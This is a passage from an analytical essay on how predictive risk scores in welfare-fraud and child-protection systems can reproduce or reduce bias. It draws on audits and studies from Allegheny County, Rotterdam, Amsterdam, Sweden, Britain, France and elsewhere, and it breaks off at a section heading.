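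Families may know least when the county screens out a report about them. If staff close the report without contacting anyone, the parents may never learn that someone called. This usually spares a family with nothing to hide some worry, but the report stays on record and can affect the score the next time someone calls. A father whose former wife makes false reports can hardly ask the county to correct a record he has never heard of, so his silence isn't evidence that he accepts it.

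Some other agencies have been more open. In 2022, Douglas County, Colorado, said it would show families their scores on request, and Larimer County planned to share them if it adopted its tool permanently. A Larimer manager told the Associated Press that withholding a score was unethical because it was the family's "life and their history". Oregon, however, did not share the scores from its statewide tool. The Associated Press gives no figures on whether parents who can see a score are more likely to dispute it.

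### Suing together

Individual victories did little to stop Robodebt. Carney sat on the tribunal, and in March 2017 he ruled that income averaging could not prove a debt. The department accepted his decision in that case but did not tell the tribunal about it in later cases. Hearings at this level were private and the tribunal did not publish its decisions, so other claimants could not cite them. The department never appealed a defeat to the next level, where decisions were usually public. In May 2018, an internal recommendation against one such appeal warned that appealing would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

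Australia's new tribunal, which opened in 2024, must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou, who led its predecessor when he gave his speech, argued that these rules would have brought Robodebt to the tribunal's attention by March 2017. Carney is less optimistic because so few wrong decisions reach the tribunal. The new tribunal quickly referred a problem with how the government assigned earnings to fortnights, but it did not detect that automated penalties for jobseekers had been unlawful since April 2022.

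In Idaho, Medicaid claimants successfully challenged the formula behind their care budgets instead of contesting a single result. The state used the formula to set budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and in 2011 many of those budgets fell sharply. The state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action brought with the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, the claimants' lawyers obtained it and had experts examine it. The experts found that the state had discarded most of its data and built the formula on a small, unreliable set of records. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the formula violated the claimants' right to due process, and the state agreed in a settlement to develop a new one.

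One person appealing her budget could have shown that she needed more hours of help. She could hardly have shown that the formula was unsound for about 4,000 people, because she had neither the data nor the statisticians. Court orders also protected members of the class who had never appealed, whether they had stayed silent out of trust, fear or exhaustion.

In Arkansas, nurses had used their judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. In 2016, the state replaced this with an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued for several recipients, and the litigation exposed mistakes in how the software handled conditions such as cerebral palsy and diabetes. In 2018, a state judge struck down the new rules because the government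 had not given the public proper notice.

The Arkansas decision did not settle how many hours of care anyone needed, and a state that loses because it gave inadequate notice can reissue the same policy with proper notice. Even so, the recipients had forced the state to open the algorithm to examination. A hearing officer checking whether the software had followed its own rules would have had little reason to require that.

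Collective cases leave people out too. Michigan's $20 million settlement over MiDAS covered only people from whom the state had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015 (Dwyer, 2022), so a claimant who paid promptly in 2014 got nothing from it.

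## How can a score repeat human bias across a whole population?

When nobody challenges a wrong decision, it stays in the agency's records, which the agency may later use to train a predictive risk model. If officials have treated one group more harshly than another, the model can give that group higher risk scores. Investigators then return to that group because of its high scores, and whatever they find goes into the records used to train the next model. How much of the old bias survives depends on which event the model predicts, whom the records cover, where managers set the cutoff and how closely officials follow the score.

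### The feedback loop

Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, each have 1,000 families on benefits, and the agency has overpaid 100 families in each. People phone the fraud line about North twice as often as about South, so the agency checks 200 families in North and 100 in South. In both neighbourhoods, one check in ten finds an overpayment, so the records show 20 cases in North and 10 in South. A model that learns from the number of recorded cases will rate a family in North as twice as risky as one in South, although the true risk is the same.

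If the agency divides next year's 300 checks in proportion to the scores, it will again check 200 families in North and 100 in South. It will find 20 cases in North and 10 in South, which will seem to confirm the model. The callers' bias persists but doesn't grow. If the agency instead checks only the families with the highest scores, the bias grows, because all 300 checks go to North and the next model learns from records that show 30 cases there and none in South.

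The designers could avoid this by training the model only on families the agency had checked, since in both neighbourhoods one in ten of those families had an overpayment. Allegheny County's developers did something similar when they trained their model on investigated reports. But unequal reporting can still affect scores, because a family's score may rise with the number of earlier reports about it. Training only on checked families also doesn't help if investigators judge the same facts more harshly in one neighbourhood.

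In child protection, high scores can also lead to removals that then seem to confirm them. An equally endangered child with a low score may never get a visit, so that score will look right in the records too. The ACLU raises this problem in its audit of the Allegheny tool and doubts that anyone can measure the tool's accuracy in the usual way while its scores influence removals.

### An outcome chosen because it was easy to predict

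Bias can enter a score through the choice of proxy outcome. A Latin American government uses a model to score 3.9 million children, supposedly for the risk that someone will violate their rights. Local offices in pilot areas get a monthly list of children in the top 5%. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe a 2019–2020 audit of the model by their organisation, Eticas. They do not name the country.

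The designers tested five proxies for serious harm and chose entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family, because the model could predict it best, not because it was closest to the harm. Many children suffer serious harm but never enter such a programme, because it has no places, a judge decides against it or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore directs staff to children who resemble the agency's past cases.

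This model scored 94% on the ranking test where Allegheny's model scored about 76%. But only about three children in 1,000 enter the programme, and the model missed roughly one in four of them at the cutoff for an alert. If the same rates held for all 3.9 million children, the model would flag 195,000, of whom about 8,500 would later enter the programme. A caseworker who hears "94% accurate" could easily put too much trust in an alert, or in the lack of one.

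Children with a relative who had passed through the child-protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. That may partly reflect real danger, but one contact with the agency, justified or not, can raise a whole family's scores. Scores also rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell. Indigenous children had higher predicted risk than others even though the designers had left indigenous status out of the model. Leaving it out made the disparity harder to monitor.

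Eticas had publicly warned before the audit that the system would end up detecting poverty, so it was not a neutral observer. The institutions that commissioned the audit never published the report, so outsiders cannot check its findings or learn whether the government acted on them.

### People missing from the data

Bias in data coverage arises when an agency has much less data on some groups than on others, which can lower those groups' scores. The Latin American model rated children with national citizenship as high risk at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children. Many migrant children have no national identification number, so the databases may contain little about them even when they are in danger. The model also scored children aged 16 and 17 every month, although its designers had left that age group out of the training data.

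In Rotterdam, a group that was underrepresented in the training data got high scores instead. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model with 315 inputs to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and it investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and found that age was its most important input, with younger people scoring higher. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample of the same size.

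How Rotterdam had chosen people to investigate also distorted the data. Some investigations were random checks, but others followed anonymous tips or covered a whole category, such as young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. Lighthouse Reports explains that if tips uncover more violations than other checks do, and more tips concern women, the model will associate women with fraud even if men break the rules just as often.

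To isolate the effect of a trait, the journalists made two copies of the training data, gave everyone in one copy one version of the trait and everyone in the other copy another, and counted how many people the model rated as high risk in each. Changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor multiplied that number by 2.22. The model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men, and people with the profile of a migrant mother more than five times as often as those with the profile of a single Dutch man. These tests show which traits raised people's risk scores, but not whether the model was wrong more often about some groups, because the city did not release the results of its investigations.

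In Rotterdam's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better than random selection. If random checks find violations in 21 out of 100 cases, checks guided by the model would find them in about 32 out of 100. The city accepted the journalists' overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It had changed the model's variables four times before suspending it in 2021.

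In Allegheny County, the unequal coverage that Eubanks described is also tied to race. An ACLU audit by Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues found that 27% of reports about Black households involved someone with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of reports about other households. For county jail records, the figures were 65% and 40%. They also cite a study finding that Black boys in the county were seven times as likely as white boys to end up in the juvenile justice system, and Black girls ten times as likely as white girls.

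When the auditors retrained the model without the juvenile probation records, it ranked pairs of children correctly 73.7% of the time, down from 73.9%. Accuracy fell by the same amount when they instead removed every variable that recorded whether a family member had ever been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits. The county could therefore have dropped either set of variables with almost no loss of accuracy.

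Dropping these records would also have done little to narrow the racial gap. Among households with at least five people on the report, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 points. Without the variables about a family's permanent history, the gap was still 15.6 points. Most of it must come from other inputs, such as earlier child-welfare reports, which are much harder to remove because they are central to the prediction.

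### Where the agency draws the line

The cutoff can create or enlarge a gap between groups even when the scores change little. When the ACLU gave each child a separate score, similar shares of Black and non-Black children received each number, except at 1 and 20. But under Allegheny's rule, which uses the highest score in the household, the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Black households also scored higher than other households with the same number of children, so household size did not explain the difference.

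The auditors simulated these results by applying the version of the model in use in 2021 to reports from 2010 to 2014. The results show which labels the tool would have produced, not what staff would have decided. The 13-point gap doesn't prove that the tool overrates the danger to Black children, because the true level of danger may differ between the groups. The auditors can't tell whether it does, because their data record removals rather than harm.

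The county never commented on the audit, although the auditors asked it to in January and February 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that the county had said it was "not aware of any concerns" from earlier evaluations about its disability-related variables, which it used because they help to predict removal. The audit suggests they help very little, since retraining the model without the behavioural-health records hardly changed its accuracy. Yet such a record could add up to three points to the score of an otherwise identical person. Youth Today reports that a county spokesman later declined to answer detailed questions about the ACLU's criticisms.

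A high cutoff also magnifies relative differences between groups. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, derive a formula for this:

*D* ∝ exp(*t* × *ρ* × *Δ*)

*D* is one group's chance of selection divided by the other's, and *t* is the cutoff. *Δ* is the difference between the groups' average risk, and *ρ* measures how closely the score tracks risk, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect ranking. The formula holds approximately when the cutoff is high and the agency selects few people.

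Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve, and one group's average is half a standard deviation higher. With a cutoff at the lower group's average, the agency selects 69% of the higher group and 50% of the lower, or 1.4 times as many. If it can afford only a few investigations and raises the cutoff by two standard deviations, it selects 6.7% and 2.3%, or 2.9 times as many. The gap falls from 19 percentage points to about four, so a budget cut can make the same model look more equal when measured by the gap and less equal when measured by the ratio. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) finds a similar pattern when an agency serves ranked categories of people in strict order until its money runs out.

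### One error in thousands of cases

When one score replaces many officials' judgements, errors that might have partly cancelled out can instead affect the whole office. One hotline worker may be too suspicious of young mothers and another too trusting. Suppose 50 workers handle equal numbers of cases, and each has a bias that typically raises or lowers the investigation rate for young mothers by ten percentage points. If these biases are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the office's overall rate is typically off by only about 1.4 points (ten divided by the square root of 50). If the office instead relies on a model that raises the rate by ten points, its overall rate is off by the full ten points.

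The cancelling helps only the average. A young mother who gets the suspicious worker gains nothing when another family gets the trusting one. Prejudices that officials share don't cancel. If all 50 workers lean five points against young mothers, so does the office's average. A model trained on their decisions may reproduce the shared prejudice without the personal quirks that used to obscure it.

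Moon and colleagues argue that the inconsistency of human decisions has protected some groups by accident. In the example with the high cutoff, making the score track risk half as closely (a *ρ* of 0.5 instead of 1) cuts the ratio between the groups from 2.9 to about 1.8. They tested the idea by adding random noise to the risk scores of 583 families at a Toronto child-protection agency, which narrowed the relative gap between families from the inner and outer city. The noise was computer-generated, so the test confirms the arithmetic on real scores but doesn't show that caseworkers' inconsistency has the same effect.

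Their result is not a good argument for keeping decisions noisy. If one group does face more danger, a more accurate score will select more of its members, which is what the agency wants. But the score may also rank people by a difference that exists only in the records. This problem is easier to find and fix in a single model than among 50 workers, because an auditor can run thousands of cases through the model and the agency can correct it once for everyone.

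### Deference as a weight

A biased score changes decisions only to the extent that officials follow it. Suppose officials using their own judgement would investigate 40% of reports about one group and 30% of reports about another, a gap of ten points. If they instead follow the score on a random half of the reports and their own judgement on the rest, the new gap is the average of their ten-point gap and the gap the score would produce alone.

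| Who decides | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| A more unequal score alone | 38% | 20% | 18 points |
| Officials giving that score half-weight | 39% | 25% | 14 points |
| A less unequal score alone | 24% | 20% | 4 points |
| Officials giving that score half-weight | 32% | 25% | 7 points |

If the score is given a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the gap is (1 − *w*) × the officials' gap + *w* × the score's gap. More deference therefore widens a disparity if the score is more unequal than the officials, but even a biased score can reduce the disparity if it is less unequal than they are. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) found that racial gaps in Allegheny narrowed after the tool was introduced, which is compatible with the ACLU's finding that the tool's labels would fall more heavily on Black households.

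The formula assumes that officials give the score the same weight for both groups, but under selective adherence they don't. Suppose officials ignore the less unequal score for the first group, because they don't believe its reassuring results, but give it half-weight for the second. They then investigate 40% of the first group and 25% of the second. This 15-point gap is wider than the gap without the score, even though the score's own gap is four points.

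An agency therefore can't predict from an audit of the model alone whether a tool will make decisions more or less equal. It also needs to know how unequal its staff's decisions were before the tool and whether staff follow the score equally for everyone. Few agencies have measured even the earlier inequality.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam measured bias in its model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted the model to send fewer applications for investigation, find problems in a larger share of those investigated, avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers. An application with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The model used 15 inputs and excluded gender, nationality and other protected traits. Its designers knew that some inputs might still act as stand-ins for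 those traits.

The city had to decide what "fair" meant. Figures for its original model, which Lighthouse Reports obtained, show why the choice mattered.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants without a problem who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
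| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. When the true rate of problems differs between two groups, a model that makes mistakes generally can't equalise all these measures at once. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

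The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Caseworkers were also biased, but they wrongly investigated women more often than men, and people with a foreign nationality somewhat less often than people with only a Dutch one. Deferring to this model would have introduced a bias against foreigners that the caseworkers did not have.

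The designers then gave different weights to the past cases in the training data. Among applications that deserved investigation, they counted those from Western nationals more heavily and those from non-Western nationals less. They did the reverse for applications without a problem. In a new test, the gap by nationality almost disappeared, and the model looked fairer overall than the caseworkers. But the change made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom the designers had not tried to protect.

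From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and these were barely more likely to find a problem than those started by caseworkers. The city shelved the project in late November.

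Nobody has established why the bias reversed. More than half the applications in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7%, so the cutoff was probably too low for real applicants. That would explain the extra investigations but not why they harmed different people. Three months of applications may also have been too few to rule out chance. Caseworkers did not screen applications during the pilot, so the city couldn't tell whether they would have done better with the same applicants.

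Privacy law kept Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual records, so it relied on the city to run the tests, and the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results. Still, the model passed a fairness test on past applications and failed it on new ones, even though the city had made fairness a goal from the start, and this main finding doesn't depend on small differences.

### Newer evidence on fraud scores

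Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to score parents who claimed an allowance for days off work with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results of 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of these cases, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases give an estimate of how often women and men made mistakes. Women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select them.

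People with a foreign background were about 2.5 times as likely to be selected as others. At least part of this difference reflected real mistakes in applications, because the model's flags were right 1.2 times as often for them as for people with a Swedish background. Even so, among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated as those with a Swedish background. The data don't separate fraud from honest mistakes.

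The agency had designed its own fairness test, which the model would have passed. A group fails the first step only if its share of the selected cases is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. The journalists calculated that a model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass.

The agency replied that wrongful selection isn't a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But being investigated is a burden, and the investigator sees only the people the model selected. Investigators who treat every file equally will preserve the imbalance, as in the Dutch example of 200 foreign families and 100 Dutch ones. The agency stopped using the model in 2025 while the data protection authority was inspecting it. The authority then closed the case without deciding whether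 the model had discriminated, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. The official who reviews a request doesn't see a score or know whether the model flagged it, and the department mixes randomly chosen requests in with the flagged ones. This removes the most obvious opportunity for deference. The random requests also give the department some information about people the model would have ignored, which helps to break the feedback loop.

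DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model flagged each group with how often officials then rejected the request. In the year to March 2025, the model found fraud about three times as effectively as random selection. It flagged some age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, although officials were less likely to reject their requests, which suggests that it flagged them too often. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but officials rejected the flagged requests at the same rate for both. DWP treats this as an inconsistency to investigate, but it could equally mean that flags were as reliable for one group as for the other.

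The department concluded that there was "minimal concern" about discrimination but said it would retrain the model. Age was the only legally protected characteristic for which it had enough data, so the analysis can't rule out bias by race, sex or disability. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The model's benefit is also small. It correctly flags about 2,300 requests a year, less than 0.2% of the total, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

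*Udbetaling Danmark som digital forvaltning* (2024), a legal article on the agency that pays most benefits in Denmark, finds gender discrimination in the agency's machine-learning checks on child-benefit recipients. It also criticizes how little outsiders can learn about the criteria.

France's family-benefits fund, Cnaf, calculates more than 13 million scores a month from data on more than 32 million people. Low income, unemployment and disability benefits all raise a score, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net. The group is one of 25 organisations asking France's highest administrative court to ban the system.

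Part of the French dispute concerns the choice to have the model predict overpayments but not underpayments. According to minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee, the reason is that claimants or local offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments. Targeting overpayments is a sensible way to recover money, but it means that a high score can lead to a repayment demand for a poor family and is much less likely to get the family money it is owed. The designers also excluded gender and nationality, according to the minutes. This prevents the model from using those traits directly, but disparities between groups can remain, as the Latin American audit found with indigenous status.

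Cnaf began using a new model in January 2026 and published its code. The campaigners say that an internal study from 2025 found discriminatory effects, and according to their court filing, La Quadrature du Net (2026), the study covered both the new model and the one it replaced. They had asked for the older model's code but had received no answer when they filed in February.

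## Do racial gaps widen or narrow when staff use a risk score?

An audit can show which families a score would select, but staff decide whom to investigate. In Allegheny County, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whom staff screen in is smaller than it would be if the score decided alone. This doesn't show that the tool made decisions more equal, because the gap might have been smaller still if staff had never seen a score. To find out what the tool changed, researchers have to compare staff decisions before and after its introduction. They have done this in Allegheny, and the gap probably narrowed somewhat after the tool arrived.

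### Staff compared with the score alone

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) simulated what would have happened from August 2016 to May 2018 if the tool alone had decided which reports to investigate. They used 51,750 records, each covering one child in one report, and kept only reports on which staff had a choice. They used recalculated scores so that the software fault would not distort the results. In the simulation, only scores of 15 or more led to an investigation. They chose this cutoff because the tool's display labelled those scores "high risk" and because it produced roughly as many investigations as staff had ordered.

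Under the simulated tool's decisions, 71% of Black children and 51% of white children would have been investigated, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff investigated about 62% and 53%, a gap of nine points. A cutoff of 15 gives the tool nearly its widest gap of any cutoff from 10 to 20, but the staff's gap was narrower at every cutoff in that range.

In April 2022, the county told the researchers that its own analysts used a different dataset and left out different reports. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with the county's data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. Under the simulated tool's decisions, 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children would have been investigated, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

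The main finding held, but the new data weakened the case for the cutoff. The simulated tool investigated 58% of all children, while staff investigated about 47%. A stricter cutoff that selected only the children who qualified for the mandatory label, about 26% of the total, would have narrowed the tool's gap to 11.7 points. A cutoff that matched the staff's rate would probably have produced a gap between 11.7 and 17.9 points, still wider than the staff's.

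The new data also reversed a finding about accuracy. Originally, the tool had been right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%, judged by later removals and new reports. With the county's data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. So there is no clear evidence that staff lost accuracy by narrowing the gap.

### Did staff correct the score's bias?

When the simulated tool's recommendation was the same, staff were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child. Among children the tool would have recommended investigating, staff screened out about 31% of the Black children and 35% of the white children. Among the rest, staff investigated about 45% of the Black children and 40% of the white children. The original paper's title suggests that staff recognised unfair scores and corrected them, but these figures allow a simpler explanation.

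Staff still narrowed the tool's racial gap because they disagreed with the tool so often, even if nobody was trying to correct the gap. Overall, they investigated about 67% of the children the tool would have investigated and 42% of those it would not. If they had applied these rates equally to both races, the gap would have been about five points instead of the nine the researchers found. The extra four points don't prove that staff were biased, since the Black children in each group may have had higher scores or more serious allegations.

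Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. Six of the screeners and three of the supervisors said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. In one case the researchers watched, a judge had asked the county to look into a child's family. The family had used public behavioural-health services more than 50 times, and its score was 20. The screener wanted to close the report because the child was already locked up.

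Four screeners and three supervisors said they did not base decisions on race. The other five screeners said they considered a family's race to account for biased reporting. One said of reports about African Americans that "a lot of them are bogus". Another was handling a report about a 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals and had not seen a dentist for five years. She believed his dentist had failed to report the family because the boy was white.

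One supervisor said the narrower gap was "not the intention, just the outcome", which fits the simpler explanation. The interviews are weak evidence about the decisions in the data because they took place about three years after the last decision. The researchers had also shown staff the racial figures before asking how they made fair decisions, which may have influenced their answers.

### Staff before and after the tool

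The same data allow a rough before-and-after comparison. In the original version, the gap fell from 11.3 points before the tool to 9 after. In the county's version, it fell only from 7.8 to 7.1, and the share of Black children staff screened in hardly changed (50.5% before, 50.2% after). Stapleton told reporters that the tool was "not decreasing the impact among Black families", in a story carried by the Pulitzer Center. Cheng and colleagues did not attribute the change they found to the tool, because county practices and state law had also changed and the mix of reports might have shifted.

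Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, made the comparison over a much longer period, using 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019 on which staff had a choice. They classed a report as Black if it named at least one Black child, and as white if it named a white child and no Black child. They measured how the gap changed when the county introduced the tool in August 2016.

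Before staff had the tool, they screened in reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points narrower, a reduction of almost a third. Part of the original gap reflected differences between the reports. Among reports with similar allegations, callers, children's ages and recalculated scores, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and 3.1 points narrower afterwards.

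The change was largest among reports with scores of 18 to 20, the range in which the tool usually makes investigation the default. The gap there fell from about nine points to about three. Staff also screened in more of these reports overall after the launch, so the gap probably narrowed mainly because they closed fewer high-scoring reports about white families.

Missed cases followed the same pattern. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a report as missed if staff closed it and a child on it entered foster care within six months. The share of reports missed fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children (a 22% fall) and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children (an 11% fall).

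The racial gap in removals from home also seems to have narrowed. Investigators don't see the score, but the gap could still narrow because the tool changed which families they visited. To measure the tool's effect, the researchers used a comparison group of reports with allegations so serious that state law requires an investigation. The tool could not affect screening decisions about those reports, so changes in that group show what else was happening in the county.

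Before the tool, discretionary reports about Black children were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to lead to removal within three months than those about white children. After the tool was introduced, this gap fell by 1.7 points, or 48%, relative to the gap for the serious reports. The margin of error runs from almost no change to the whole gap disappearing, and the estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level. A simple before-and-after comparison gives a similar fall of 1.9 points with a smaller margin of error, but it can't separate the tool's effect from that of other changes in the county.

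The 3.3-point fall in the screening gap is much larger than the 0.7-point fall in the data that the county sent Stapleton and Cheng's team. One analysis counts reports and the other counts individual children. They also cover different years, which matters because the gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then widened again in the yearly figures of Rittenhouse and colleagues. The improvement lasted only among high-scoring reports.

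### How both results can be true

The previous section showed that giving more weight to a score widens a disparity if the score is more unequal than staff's own decisions. That calculation assumed that staff give the score the same weight on every report, but a default for high scores affects only reports with high scores.

Suppose staff receive 100 reports about each of two groups. The score is high for 40 reports in the first group and 20 in the second. Working alone, staff investigate 36 of the 40 and 10 of the 20. They also investigate 40% of the remaining reports in each group. The agency then makes investigation the default for high scores, and staff always follow the default.

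| Who decides | First group investigated | Second group investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 36 + 24 = 60 | 10 + 32 = 42 | 18 points |
| Score alone, high scores only | 40 | 20 | 20 points |
| Staff following the default for high scores | 40 + 24 = 64 | 20 + 32 = 52 | 12 points |

Using the score alone produces the widest racial gap. When staff follow the score by default on high-scoring reports and use their own judgement on the rest, the gap is a third narrower than when they decide every report themselves. It narrows because the default stops staff from passing over high-scoring families in the second group, half of whom they had not been pursuing.

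Whether the default widens or narrows the gap depends on how staff decided before. If they had been investigating 30 of the 40 high-scoring families in the first group and 14 of the 20 in the second, the default would have added ten investigations in the first group and six in the second, widening the gap from 16 to 20. A default narrows the gap only if staff had been investigating families in the first group sufficiently more often than families with the same high score in the second.

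In Allegheny, Black children were more likely than white children to qualify for the mandatory label (32.5% against 20.8%), but before the tool was introduced, staff treated reports with equally high scores differently by race. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the default played an important part in narrowing the racial gap.

The software fault weakens that conclusion. During the early period, it removed the mandatory label from about two thirds of the reports that should have had it, and staff screened in those reports about as often as the ones that kept it. Rittenhouse and colleagues sorted reports by scores recalculated with a later model, so their top group includes many reports for which staff never saw a default. They say the fault affected only a small fraction of reports, but that is hard to reconcile with the later count, in which most scores were at least slightly wrong.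 Part of the narrowing may therefore have come from something other than the default.

### How strong is the before-and-after evidence?

The estimates show the tool's effect only if the racial gap would have stayed about the same without the tool, an assumption called parallel trends. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no steady trend in the gap before 2016, although the quarterly figures are noisy. They accounted for changes in the kinds of allegation and caller, and for reports involving drugs, because the opioid crisis mainly affected white communities. Any other explanation must also account for why the gap narrowed most among high-scoring reports.

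A single event in 2016 could still have affected the two groups differently. The researchers say they know of no other screening change connected with the launch, but the county's outside evaluators described several. One loosened the rule on visiting households with young children before closing a report. Reports about Black children tend to include more young children, so this change may have affected Black families more. The study controls for children's ages, but that doesn't remove the effect of a new rule for children of a particular age.

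The study's claim that decisions improved for both races depends on treating removal as a sign of danger. If officials remove Black children on weaker grounds than white children, some of the Black children who entered foster care would have been safe at home. For those children, the study would count closing the report as a mistake and investigating it as justified, so biased removals can make part of a racial gap look warranted.

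Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that officials sometimes remove children wrongly, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens, so a change in missed cases is still informative. They estimate that staff had been roughly 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to screen in a report about a Black child than one about a white child in the same danger, and that the difference fell to between 6 and 7 points. Their argument is a reasonable defence of the comparison over time, but it helps less in judging the gap that remains, because these figures also use removal to decide which children were in danger.

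Investigations that did not lead to a removal became less common among low- and medium-scoring reports but more common among high-scoring ones. Some of these families may have received useful help, while others were investigated unnecessarily. The share of investigations that ended without confirmed maltreatment fell at every risk level, so the extra investigations were not obviously wasted.

Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a company that sells data analysis. Their involvement is a reason to look for independent evidence, which so far is mixed. Cheng and colleagues describe the county's outside evaluation as finding a narrower racial gap in screening but possibly a wider one in accuracy. The blog Child Welfare Monitor, in *Using algorithms in child welfare*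 (2023), summarizes the same evaluation as finding no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes between racial or ethnic groups.

### Race and income in other counties

The largest study outside Allegheny, *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann 2024), used records of more than a million investigations in 121 counties across eight states. These counties used predictive tools during investigations, when caseworkers decide whether maltreatment occurred, rather than earlier, to screen new reports. In 116 of them, the tool was Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which flags a child whose predicted chance of another confirmed case within a year is above 50%. After a flag, the caseworker usually reviews the file in depth and a supervisor reviews it separately.

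Eiermann compared investigations from the year after each county adopted its tool with investigations from the year before, matching children by county, race, gender, type of allegation and history of confirmed maltreatment. After adoption, the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points, or about 4% of the usual rate. It fell by 0.8 points for Black children and 1.2 points for Hispanic children. The 0.5-point fall for white children could be due to chance.

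The falls for Black and white children differ by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error, so they don't establish that the gap between the two groups narrowed. When Eiermann used only the third to tenth months after adoption, to give staff time to start using the tool, the fall for Black children disappeared and confirmations for white children rose by one point. The result for Hispanic children held up in that check. But a test with a false adoption date, one year too early, found a rise of 1.3 points for Hispanic children, so their rate may have been changing for other reasons.

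The study is also relevant to Eubanks's criticism that such tools profile the poor. Eiermann did not have the agencies' scores, so he estimated each child's risk from age, gender and earlier contact with the child-protection system. Among the tenth of children with the highest estimated risk, confirmations rose by 2.1 points after agencies adopted the tools. These children were 1.4 times as likely as the average child in the study to come from a family on public assistance, and 2.2 times as likely as children in the lowest-risk tenth.

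Eiermann concludes that the tools increased confirmations among poor children, but he inferred this from who was in the highest-risk group rather than estimating the change separately for poorer and better-off families. The increase could have fallen mainly on poor families within that group, or equally on everyone with a long record. Comparing poor and better-off children with similar histories would test Eubanks's charge more directly. The data also can't show whether the extra confirmations were mistakes or cases that investigators would previously have missed. Eiermann found no evidence that the tools reduced later confirmed maltreatment, which was one of their purposes.

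The randomised trials add little on race. Grimon and Mills found a drop in investigations of low-scoring Black children in Larimer County, but this result is based on very few children. The Northampton researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps. The studies of the Douglas County trial described earlier give no results by race.

### What following a default can change

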